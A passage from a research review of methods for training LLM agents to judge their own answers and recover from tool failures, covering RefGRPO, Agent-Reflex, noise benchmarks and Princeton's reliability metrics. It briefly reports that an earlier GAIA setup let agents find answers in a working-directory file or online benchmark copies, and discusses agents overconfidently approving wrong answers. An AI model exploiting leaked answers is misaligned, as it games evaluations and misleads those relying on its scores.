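| Wrong | 313 | 249 | 235 |
| Wrong and flagged | 28 | 39 | 15 |
| Wrong and not flagged | 285 | 210 | 220 |
| **Share of errors flagged** | **9%** | **16%** | **6%** |

These counts are approximate because they are derived from rounded averages. Repeating the calculation for each of the five test sets, using the appendix, gives overall rates within half a percentage point of these. RefGRPO flagged a smaller share of errors than outcome-only training on every set. As another check, the paper's own error-detection test found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 26.3% of its errors in single-turn tests after outcome-only training. The same algebra, averaged over the five sets, gives 26.2%.

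Underconfidence fell so much because the agent flagged far fewer answers. RefGRPO removed 26 of the 28 false alarms, but also 24 of the 39 correct warnings. Although the agent made fewer errors, slightly more of them reached the user without a warning.

Zhu also compares the agent with two other 7-billion-parameter models trained to write SQL, by subtracting each model's accuracy from its reflection accuracy. RefGRPO scores +1.3, SQL-R1 +0.2 and OmniSQL −1.0. But the model trained on outcomes alone scores +1.1, nearly as high as RefGRPO. The score equals correct warnings minus false alarms (*x* − *y*), so it hardly changes when an agent gives fewer of both by similar amounts.

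### Whether fewer flags are a bad thing

RefGRPO's agent is still better for some purposes. Suppose every flag triggers a second attempt, which repairs half of the flagged wrong answers but spoils all of the flagged right ones. After outcome-only training, the agent would repair about 19 answers per thousand and spoil 28. After RefGRPO, it would repair about 7 and spoil 2. By the earlier break-even rule, only the RefGRPO agent's flags, though few, are worth acting on.

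If a user accepts every answer the agent calls right, RefGRPO delivers about 40 more right answers per thousand than the ordinary agent, and about 10 more wrong ones. The ordinary agent is better only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could easily be true of a medical or financial database, but is less likely for casual questions about sales.

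The loss of warnings also varied with the model and the kind of test. These are the derived shares of errors flagged:

| Agent | Outcome only | RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, multi-turn | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen 3B, multi-turn | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen 3B, single-turn | 30% | 32% |
| Llama 3B, single-turn | 50% | 44% |

The third row shows the method's best result. The agent still flagged about 30% of errors, while its false alarms fell from about 2% of all answers to 0.1%. In the paper's error-detection test, the share of its flags that were correct rose from 76.3% to at least 98.7%.

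Qwen 3B flags fewer of its errors in the multi-turn tests, probably because it can use the extra turns to fix the obvious ones. An agent that sees an error message rewrites its query, so the errors left at the end are mostly queries that ran and returned something believable. The model can therefore flag few of its final errors even if it corrected many earlier ones. These figures don't measure those earlier corrections.

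Comparing the models before and after training only partly supports the credit-assignment explanation. In single-turn tests, Qwen 3B flagged roughly 45% of its errors before outcome-only training and 30% after, as the explanation predicts. But the 7B model's rate rose from 9% to 16%, although its reward did not favour admitting failure.

### The schedule decides how many warnings survive

Zhu tested several settings of the bonus on Qwen 3B in the multi-turn tests. The last two columns are derived in the same way as before:

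| Bonus | Accuracy | Chow score | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 70.8 | 21% | 25 |
| 0.1 throughout | 72.5 | 72.6 | 16% | 4 |
| 0.2 throughout | 71.5 | 71.9 | 22% | 2 |
| 0.1, then none | 72.9 | 73.1 | 13% | 2 |

A permanent bonus of 0.2 comes closest to what the method is meant to achieve. The agent flags as many errors as it does without a bonus and raises hardly any false alarms, but it loses one point of accuracy. Its Chow score is lower than the scheduled version's because, with β at 0.1, ten correct warnings count as much as one right answer. Someone who needs the warnings could reasonably prefer the permanent bonus.

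Turning the bonus off for the last third of training seems to lose some of them. During that period the agent is rewarded only for the outcome, which brings back the pressure against admitting failure that the bonus was supposed to counter.

The form of the bonus probably matters too. The agent loses the same bonus for a missed error as for a false alarm, so it gets the most reward by calling an answer right whenever it estimates the chance of success at above 50%. If it rates most of its wrong answers as more likely right than wrong, it has no reason to flag them. A larger bonus for catching an error than for confirming a success would encourage it to flag answers at a lower chance of error, but the experiments did not include one.

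### Some of the missed errors may be right answers

All these rates assume that the benchmark marks answers correctly, which is a poor assumption for BIRD. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts check an official subset of BIRD's development set and found errors in 52.8% of the examples. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the official query also counts kindergarten. An agent that correctly left out kindergarten might get no credit, and its accurate claim of success would then count as overconfidence.

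Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 existing agents, and one agent's score rose from 62% to 81%. RefGRPO's agent appears most overconfident on BIRD, where 36.8% of the answers it calls right are marked wrong, but errors in the benchmark may account for some of that figure. The audit did not cover the four Spider sets that Zhu used, where the detection rate also fell.

Wrong labels do more damage in training than in testing. If a reference query in the training data is wrong, the bonus rewards the agent for doubting a right answer.

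### Using the verdict as a reward or a filter

An agent that can judge its own answers could in principle keep learning without an answer key. To test this, Zhu stopped the single-turn training of Qwen 3B early, then trained it for two more passes through the data with the agent's own verdict as the only reward. Zhu masked the verdict in this phase so that the agent could not learn directly to write "right" more often.

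Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9% for the agent that started from RefGRPO, and from 68.3% to 68.8% for the one that started from outcome-only training. The outcome-only agent soon approved nearly all of its own answers, so there were almost no differences in reward within each group for GRPO to learn from. The RefGRPO agent approved about 83% of its answers and kept improving.

This is better evidence for the method than the underconfidence figures, because it tests whether the verdicts are useful. But it comes from the single-turn 3-billion-parameter agent, which still flagged about a third of its errors. The 7-billion-parameter multi-turn agent approves about 98% of its answers, close to the rate at which the ordinary agent stopped learning, and the paper does not repeat the experiment with it. Good judgment may also not be enough in other environments. *S3Gym* (2026) compared the scores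 agents gave their own game moves with the real rewards, and found that even accurate judgments of single moves did not guarantee improvement.

The other test used the verdict to choose among answers. The agent answered each question eight times, and Zhu measured the average accuracy of the answers it approved. A question scored zero if it approved none of them. The figures are for Qwen 3B:

| Test | Training | All eight answers | Approved answers | Gain |
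|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Outcome only | 69.2 | 69.8 | +0.6 |
| Single-turn | RefGRPO | 70.3 | 71.9 | +1.6 |
| Multi-turn | Outcome only | 72.3 | 73.2 | +0.9 |
| Multi-turn | RefGRPO | 72.5 | 73.6 | +1.1 |

These gains are small for eight times the work, and in the multi-turn test RefGRPO's advantage is only 0.2 points. On BIRD, selection helped the ordinary agent more than the RefGRPO agent in both tests. The table also doesn't compare selection with a majority vote over the same eight answers.

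### Asking for a probability, or asking earlier

A yes-or-no verdict hides the difference between an answer that is 55% likely to be right and one that is 99% likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already trained models to state a probability with each answer, using a method called RLCR. These models judge their answers without feedback from an environment. If *q* is the stated probability and *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, as set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is

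$$R = r - (q - r)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. The model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. Deliberately giving wrong answers with low confidence doesn't help, because a wrong answer scores at most zero and a right one scores at least zero. Users who see a probability can also decide how likely an error must be before they check an answer, whereas RefGRPO fixes that threshold during training.

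Zhu says RefGRPO could be extended to such probabilities, but GRPO may be a poor way to train a model to state them. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene experiments, rewarding it according to the probability it had given to the actual result. With standard GRPO, its stated probabilities differed from the real frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. Without the division by the standard deviation, which RefGRPO keeps, the gap was about 4 points.

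*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model predict, before it gets feedback, whether its action will succeed. If the prediction turns out wrong, the attempt gets double weight in training. On a tool-use task, this lowered the share of predicted successes that failed from 40.7% to 33.6% by the end of training, with accuracy about the same.

Their results also show that the more common mistake depends on the task. On single-turn tasks, 34.1% of attempts were failures that the model had expected to succeed, and only 2.7% were successes that it had expected to fail. In conversations with a simulated user, 14% to 35% of attempts were unexpected successes, and 4% to 5% were unexpected failures. Zhu's 7-billion-parameter agent showed a pattern similar to the single-turn tasks. After outcome-only training, about 21% of its answers were wrong answers it had judged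 correct, and about 3% were right answers it had doubted. RefGRPO mostly fixed the smaller problem, the right answers that the agent had doubted.

At the strongest setting in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model collapsed in the opposite direction and came to predict failure almost every time. This lowered its overconfidence to 2.5% but made its predictions nearly useless.

*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a search agent by scoring its answer after a self-assessment, rather than the verdict itself. The agent earns 1 point if the answer ends up right, whether or not it was right before, and loses 0.1 if the answer stays wrong. If the assessment turns a right answer into a wrong one, the agent loses 2 points.

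## Agent-Reflex: training an 8-billion-parameter agent to recover from tool failures

The database used by RefGRPO's agent accurately returns the result of each query, even if that result is an error message. Tools in real use are less reliable. They time out, deny access, or return half a list as if it were complete. In October 2026, Dong and colleagues at Renmin University of China and the National University of Singapore published Agent-Reflex, a method that trains a small agent on such failures. It raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, from 40.2 to 58.6 across five agent benchmarks, compared with 64.4 for GPT-5.2. On tests with added noise (faulty tool returns and disruptive user messages), Qwen3-8B's score rose from 12.3 to 29.1, compared with 55.8 for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement appears to be in general tool use, but there is some evidence that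 the agent also handles tool failures better.

### Environments with faulty tools

The researchers started from the descriptions of 557 heavily used services on Smithery, a public registry of tools for language models. The services cover subjects such as hotel bookings, share prices and academic papers. The agent trains on simulations of these services rather than the live versions. For each simulation, a research agent built a database and a coding agent wrote tools to read and change it. Each simulation has 60 tasks and programs that check whether an attempt succeeded.

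To make the failures realistic, Dong and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks and recorded 177,700 tool returns. About 14% of them, or 24,510, were errors, which fell into eight families:

| Failure | Share | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry a few times, then try another server |
| No permission | 17.9% | Renew the login or ask for access |
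| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the action went through, then retry |
| Item not found | 10.5% | Check the identifier or search for the item |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Fix the call before repeating it |
| General failure | 8.3% | Read the error, then choose a response |
| Too many requests | 4.5% | Slow down or combine requests |
| Connection error | 0.3% | Treat it as temporary unless it keeps happening |

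An agent that always retries would handle the first family well but the second badly. After a timeout, the first attempt may have worked, so a blind retry can book the customer a second hotel room.

In the training environments, each tool return has a 20% chance of being replaced by a failure, so an attempt with ten tool calls includes at least one failure about 89% of the time. All eight failure families are equally likely, so the agent gets as much practice with rare connection errors as with server outages. The researchers kept a task with failures only if an agent could still complete it.

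### Turning failures into rules

Nine open models, from 4 to 284 billion parameters, attempt every task. The largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the checking program both judge each attempt, and the researchers discard attempts on which the two disagree. For each failed attempt, they record the first wrong step and save the state of the environment just before it.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes recovery rules. Each rule describes when it applies, what tends to go wrong, whether to retry, ask the user or give up, and whether the action can be undone. Rules apply to a service rather than a single task, so the comparisons for each service must come from at least five tasks. This process produced 1,170 rules, or about two per service.

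The appendix lists the rules for a hotel-booking service. Agents had mixed up hotels or rates from different searches and booked rooms without checking that they were still available. Under the rules, agents must stay within one search session, check that the rate belongs to the chosen hotel, and treat a payment link as the start of a booking rather than proof that it is complete.

In an invented example of such a failure, a customer wants a double room for next weekend. The agent finds the hotel and asks for its rates, but the request times out. It then tries to book with a rate from an earlier search for different dates, which is still in its context, and the booking fails. Another model gets the same timeout, asks for the rates again and books the right room. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses comparisons like this one to write the rule about staying within one search session.

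### Showing the rule, then deleting it

The second stage teaches Qwen3-8B to follow the rules without having them in its prompt. The model sees a rule while it generates a training example, and the researchers delete the rule before training on the result. The hotel failure could produce three kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Where the agent starts | Extra text while it generates | What it trains on |
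|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Just before the wrong booking | The rule | The history and the new continuation |
| Restart | At the beginning | The rule | The customer's request and the new attempt |
| User correction | Just before the wrong booking | "That price is for other dates. Please check mine." | The history, the customer's message and the new continuation |

If *h* is the history up to the error, κ the rule and *y* the continuation, a repair example is generated and trained like this:

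$$y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid h, \kappa) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y \mid h)$$

The rule appears in the first expression but not in the second, so training makes the agent more likely to act as it would if it were given the rule.

Restart examples cover attempts where the plan was wrong from the beginning. In the third kind of example, GPT-4.1 plays the customer and turns the rule into an ordinary message. This message stays in the training data because a real agent would see it too. Some of the simulated customers give vague or deliberately wrong advice, so the agent doesn't learn to give in to every objection.

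Qwen3-8B generates all the continuations itself, and an example counts only if the checking program accepts the outcome. These examples and the model's ordinary successes total 54,000 trajectories.

The repair examples don't teach the agent to deal with the effects of a mistake, which is a difficult part of recovery. The environment returns to its state before the wrong action, so the agent never has to cancel the wrong booking. STeP's student, by contrast, had to continue from the state its mistake had produced.

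### Re-scoring the agent's own actions

The last stage is reinforcement learning on 2,500 tasks from EnvScaler, an earlier project that also builds training environments. The agent attempts each task eight times, two of them with faulty tools, without seeing any rules, and GRPO compares the eight results. Used alone, GRPO would give every step in an attempt equal credit, and the agent would learn nothing from a task if all eight attempts failed.

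Dong and colleagues therefore add a second signal, using a formula from an earlier method called SEED. After each attempt, the same model calculates how likely each of its tokens would have been if the rules for that service had been in the prompt. It doesn't write anything new or call any tools. The change in log-probability sets a weight for each token:

$$\Delta = \log \pi(\text{token} \mid h, \kappa) - \log \pi(\text{token} \mid h) \qquad\qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

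Training then pushes up the probability of each token in proportion to γ. For the hotel example, with invented probabilities, β set to 1 and each action treated as a single token, the weights are:

| Action after the timeout | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the rates again | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Book with the old rate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

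Training slightly reinforces even the bad action. But probabilities have to add up to 1, so over many attempts the action with the larger weight becomes more likely and the other less likely. This signal varies from step to step, and it remains even when all eight attempts fail.

### Results without added noise

Two of the five benchmarks matter most here because the noise tests also use them. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The agent has to follow a written policy, and the customer can also change the shared data. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel, and some of its tasks combine them. The other three test various kinds of tool use.

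| Model or method | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | BFCL V4 | ACEBench | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 | 69.1 | 40.2 |
| Agent-R | 7.3 | 30.6 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 73.7 | 40.1 |
| Reflexion | 6.8 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 44.7 |
| EnvScaler | 15.8 | 37.9 | 47.6 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 50.9 |
| Agent-World | 14.5 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 53.6 |
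| **Agent-Reflex** | 17.5 | 62.1 | 52.9 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.7 | 80.0 | 62.9 | 68.0 | 73.3 | 64.4 |

On average, Agent-Reflex closes about 76% of the gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2. It beats GPT-5.2 on ACEBench and ToolSandbox, but closes only 23% of the gap on VitaBench. GPT-5.2 was the weakest of the three proprietary models in the comparison. Agent-Reflex closes 56% of the gap between Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 72.8.

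About half of the gain on τ²-Bench comes from the telecoms tasks, where the score rose from 18.0 to 71.9.

Reflexion added 4.5 points without training, although it made the model worse on VitaBench. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore benefit from the method, unlike StarChat in the original experiments.

Agent-R, which trains on failed attempts spliced to successful ones, brought no overall gain: it helped on τ²-Bench and ToolSandbox but hurt on the other three benchmarks. This casts doubt on how well its training carries over to new kinds of task, but I would not read it as a refutation of Agent-R. Its developers had tested it in different environments and released neither an 8-billion-parameter model nor their training data, so Dong and colleagues had to rebuild it.

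Agent-World gives a rough idea of how much an agent can improve without training on reflection. It trains agents in many ordinary environments and improved by 13.4 points, compared with 18.4 for Agent-Reflex. It is not a proper control because its environments and training tasks were different, and its score is also a reproduction.

### The same agents under noise

The noise tests come from *AgentNoiseBench*, for which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected common disruptions from logs of people using agents. Users gave vague or contradictory instructions or changed the subject, and tools failed, left out data or returned false information. A language model inserts these disruptions into τ²-Bench and VitaBench tasks. The researchers tuned that model's instructions to disrupt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping every task solvable.

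Across 24 models, noise lowered accuracy by 20.8% on average. Faulty tools lowered it more than difficult users did. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a muddled user means but cannot infer the contents of a tool result it never received.

They also found that models trained to reason at length were generally no more robust than others. These models often mistook the noise for a meaningful signal and built elaborate explanations around it. This suggests that more reflection alone may not protect an agent from faulty tools, since reflection can also lead the agent to believe a false result.

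Under noise, Agent-Reflex closes only 39% of the gap to GPT-5.2, down from 76% without it. Most of the drop occurs because the noise tests leave out the two benchmarks on which Agent-Reflex beats GPT-5.2, not because the small agent is much more fragile. On τ²-Bench and VitaBench alone, using the clean scores listed next to the noisy ones, the agent closes about 44% of the gap before any noise is added.

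A better way to measure fragility is the share of its clean score that an agent keeps under noise:

| Agent | τ²-Bench, tool noise | τ²-Bench, user noise | τ²-Bench, average | VitaBench, tool noise | VitaBench, user noise | VitaBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 54% | 100% | 77% | 29% | 48% | 39% |
| EnvScaler | 55% | 88% | 72% | 32% | 86% | 59% |
| Agent-Reflex | 62% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 87% | 70% |
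| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

On τ²-Bench, Agent-Reflex keeps slightly less of its score than the untrained model. The separate columns for tool noise and user noise are more encouraging. Agent-Reflex keeps more of its score under tool noise on both benchmarks than EnvScaler, whose tasks it shares in the last stage of training, and about the same under user noise. We would expect this if practice with failing tools had taught it something specific. The practice with user corrections has no visible effect on these figures.

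The VitaBench percentages are unreliable because the underlying scores are so low. The untrained model kept 39% of its score, which fell from 11.4 to 4.4. But Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on noisy VitaBench tasks in *Learning to Act under Noise*, and by their figures it kept 68%. Agent-Reflex's 70% would be almost no improvement on that.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 has a similar problem. Its scores in the noise tests come from Wang and colleagues, who used a quarter of the tasks and reported a score of 53.0 on VitaBench without noise. Dong and colleagues report 37.7 in their main results. Combining that figure with the noisy score of 45.0 would make GPT-5.2 appear to do better with faulty tools than with working ones.

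### How much of the gain is recovery?

Agent-Reflex beats EnvScaler by 10.9 points in the noise tests (29.1 against 18.2), mostly because it also scores higher without added noise. If noise had reduced its scores by the same proportions as EnvScaler's, it would still have scored 27.4. By this estimate, about nine of the 10.9 points come from its higher scores without added noise, and fewer than two come from losing less to noise. The split is rough, because agents also make and repair mistakes in tests without added noise, so some of the nine points could reflect better recovery too.

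The appendix prints rules for five services, but only two of the five sets of observed mistakes mention a failed call or a service error. The other three concern mistakes such as updating a record in the wrong table or ignoring the requested dates. Checking identifiers and dates is good practice whether or not a tool has failed, which may be why the clean scores rose so much.

The noise threw the untrained model off course in 56.1% of its attempts, EnvScaler in 44.8% and Agent-Reflex in 28.5%, which is the most direct evidence of robustness. Agent-Reflex also led on all 13 types of noise tested, though its lead over EnvScaler was statistically clear for only three. Two of those were misleading and incomplete tool returns, which is a little surprising because the failures injected in training were all explicit errors. The rules encourage the agent to check results, and that habit is a more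 likely cause than practice with error messages.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the gains are "repair, not tolerance". I don't think their measure can show this, because it counts an attempt as a success only if the final result is right and the noise never led the agent into a wrong step. An agent can get full credit for retrying after a timeout, but none if it believes a false price, notices the mistake two steps later and fixes it. The measure therefore excludes self-correction after an agent has been misled, which was the original question about small agents.

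Removing parts of the method gives some idea of what each contributes, again only under noise:

| Version | τ²-Bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without repair examples | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Without restart examples | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| Without user corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Without re-scoring | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| Re-scoring without weights | 44.5 | 10.4 |

Repair examples matter most, which fits the claim that recovery can be taught. However, removing a kind of example presumably also reduces the amount of training data. There is no comparison with an agent trained only on its own ordinary successes and then on the same reinforcement-learning tasks, so we can't tell how much the three kinds of reflective example contribute together.

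The last row also suggests that a one-point difference in this table may mean very little. In the published formula, the rule affects training only through the weights. If the version in that row simply made all the weights equal, the rule had no influence, yet that version still scored almost a point higher than the one without re-scoring.

### A cleaner test of training with noise

*Learning to Act under Noise* includes the comparison missing here. Its method, NoisyAgent, also trains Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with some attempts under noise, but it uses no rules or written reflections. Training starts without noise. Whenever the gap in success rate between clean and noisy attempts falls below five percentage points, the noise becomes harder and affects more attempts, up to half of them.

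Agent-Reflex puts all eight attempts, six clean and two noisy, in one group, whereas NoisyAgent compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts. If all six clean attempts succeed and both noisy ones fail, each failure gets an advantage of −1.73, even if the agent responded sensibly to a broken tool. Dong and colleagues chose the mixed group so that noisy failures would not be compared separately. They report that their training beats NoisyAgent's on the same tasks, but the methods differ in other ways, so that result doesn't show which grouping is better.

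These are averages over the three domains in each benchmark, worked out from the published scores:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench, clean | τ²-Bench, noisy | Share kept | VitaBench, clean | VitaBench, noisy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 22.7 | 80% | 10.3 | 7.0 | 68% |
| Without noise | 41.0 | 32.9 | 80% | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69% |
| With noise (NoisyAgent) | 42.8 | 37.6 | 88% | 17.1 | 14.2 | 83% |

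Ordinary training made the agent much better at its tasks but no more robust to noise. Adding noise to the training barely changed its clean scores and raised the share of those scores it kept under noise. The same pattern appears with Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size. This is the best evidence so far that a small agent can learn robustness to noise, and that it doesn't gain this automatically by becoming more capable.

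The amount of noise in training matters a great deal. On VitaBench's delivery tasks, an agent trained with noise in every attempt scored 14.75 when tested without noise, only a point above the untrained model. The full method scored 22.25.

In one test, a customer asked the untrained model for help returning a keyboard and a mouse while the shop's tools intermittently gave errors. The model checked the customer's identity, found both orders and got confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. Chen and colleagues looked at 23 shop tasks that NoisyAgent solved under noise and the untrained model did not. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered the right information but failed to take the decisive action. It had apparently lost track of the task, which is a different problem from failing to notice a mistake.

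NoisyAgent had an easier test than Agent-Reflex. According to the appendix, it trained on tasks from the same two benchmarks, and several of its developers also worked on AgentNoiseBench, so the noise in training and testing was similar. Agent-Reflex was tested on unfamiliar noise and still scored higher overall, 29.1 against 25.9, although NoisyAgent scored higher on VitaBench. NoisyAgent's figures also come from its own paper and are average success rates, while Agent-Reflex was held to a stricter standard that required it never to be diverted from its task.

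Unlike those two studies, *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) measures repair by itself, starting each test from a tool call that has already failed. Qwen3-4B repaired 9.6% of these failures on the first try before training and 14.9% afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.7% to 4.7%, and reached 26.4% with five tries. Prompting the models to correct themselves helped only a little. Training helped, but both models still failed to repair most of the calls on the first try.

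### Larger models behind the small one

Agent-Reflex relies heavily on other models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built the environments, GPT-4.1 played the users, and the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model diagnosed the failures and wrote the rules. As Dong and colleagues stress, Qwen3-8B generated everything it was trained to reproduce. This may be a sensible division of labour, given that Light and colleagues' small model learned more from its own explanations than from a teacher's. But Dong and colleagues say that Qwen3-8B is not reliable enough to diagnose the failures itself. The rules are also fixed once written, so a service that changes its tools may need a new round of failures and comparisons.

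The base model dates the results even more than the comparison with GPT-5.2 does. According to the model card *Qwen3.5 4B*, the newer Qwen3.5-9B scores 79.1 on τ²-Bench, 29.8 on VitaBench and 66.1 on BFCL V4. Agent-Reflex scored 62.1, 17.5 and 52.9. The comparison is loose because Qwen's developer reported the newer scores itself and used a corrected version of the airline tasks. Still, a developer who wanted a better small agent in late 2026 would probably have gained more by switching to the newer model than by training the old one with Agent-Reflex. It is unclear whether the method would improve Qwen3.5, and the answer could be different under noise.

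No one seems to have independently replicated Agent-Reflex yet. It should be easier to check than Agent-R or NoisyAgent, because Dong and colleagues say they are releasing the trained model, rules, training data and code.

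## Princeton's measurements of agent reliability

Nearly all the results so far are averages, which don't show whether an agent that completed a task today will complete it again tomorrow. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. The first always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, so its owner can identify that task and give it to someone else. The second has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, so its owner can't predict which attempts will fail. If eight customers send it the same request, it will serve all eight correctly only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8).

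Researchers write the probability of succeeding in all *k* runs as pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* runs. More runs raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the reliability of 15 commercial models. They found that accuracy had improved greatly over two years, but reliability only slightly. They did not test small open agents or compare agents with and without reflection, so any conclusions about reflection must be inferred from their results.

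### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, took their dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. They split the four dimensions into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What it asks | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, cost |
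| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

For outcome consistency, each task gets a score of

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completed that task. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. An agent with a 90% chance on every task has a consistency of 0.64, which is 0.8 squared. So does an agent with a 10% chance on every task, because it fails as dependably as the other succeeds. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is any good. Pass^k does separate the two, since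 the weaker agent would succeed eight times in a row about once in 100 million tries.

The score is also too high, on average, when there are only a few runs. An agent that succeeds or fails at random, like a tossed coin, should score 0. Over five runs it averages 0.2, because five tosses never split evenly and sometimes all land the same way.

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without injected tool faults:

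$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% without faults to 60% with them scores 0.75. This measure is similar to the share of its clean score that Agent-Reflex kept under noise, but it is capped at 1, even if an agent does better with faults.

The Brier score covers predictability. If *c* is the agent's stated confidence in a result and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

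$$1 - \text{average of } (c - y)^2 \text{ over all tasks}$$

RLCR uses the same squared penalty in its reward. To do well, an agent needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that tasks given 70% confidence succeed about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so its owner knows how many results are wrong but not which ones to check.

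Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by having another model, GPT-4o, check the record of each run for broken rules, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

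None of the twelve metrics measures self-correction. An agent that books the wrong flight, notices and fixes it gets the same mark for the outcome as one that booked the right flight at once. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adopt the four dimensions and add recoverability and governability. Recoverability, the closest of the six to reflection, covers whether failures can be detected, stopped and reversed. Governability covers whether people can audit and constrain the system over time. They also count declining to answer as reliable behaviour when an agent notices that its reasoning lacks support. In the Princeton tests, an agent that admits it has no answer still fails the task, although stating low confidence would help its Brier score.

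### How the tests worked

GAIA is a set of questions that most people can answer with some patience, but they take several steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of them at three levels of difficulty. The agent gets credit only if its short final answer matches the reference answer.

τ-bench is the predecessor of τ²-Bench, the customer-service simulation used to test Agent-Reflex. The agent succeeds only if the customer database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26.

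The models range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, both from early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. The study's protocol calls for each model to attempt each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Outputs still vary at zero because of rounding and the way servers group requests. The reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their defaults, which may have made them look less consistent.

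Further runs tested robustness. In one set, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions the way a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations and typos. In another, the tools returned the same data under different field names and date formats. In a third, 20% of tool calls ran into a fault. After finishing a task, the agent reread its whole conversation and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. This is the third kind of reflection described at the start, in which an agent judges its finished work.

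Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the study, describes two corrections to the earlier preprint. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task whose runs did not all agree. The GAIA setup also let agents find the answers in a file in their working directory or in online copies of the benchmark. The results below come from the corrected version.

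### Much higher accuracy, slightly higher reliability

These are the averages over both benchmarks for the oldest model in the study and for GPT-5.5:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so comparing this pair makes the progress look larger than it is. Nearly all of the rise in reliability comes from predictability.

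Some of that rise probably has little to do with self-knowledge. An agent that always claimed 95% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.28 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench and 0.81 at GPT-5.5's. The models' actual scores were 0.38 and 0.84. An overconfident agent can therefore become much more "predictable" just by succeeding more often. Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents as severely overconfident on τ-bench, with only modest improvement in newer Claude models.

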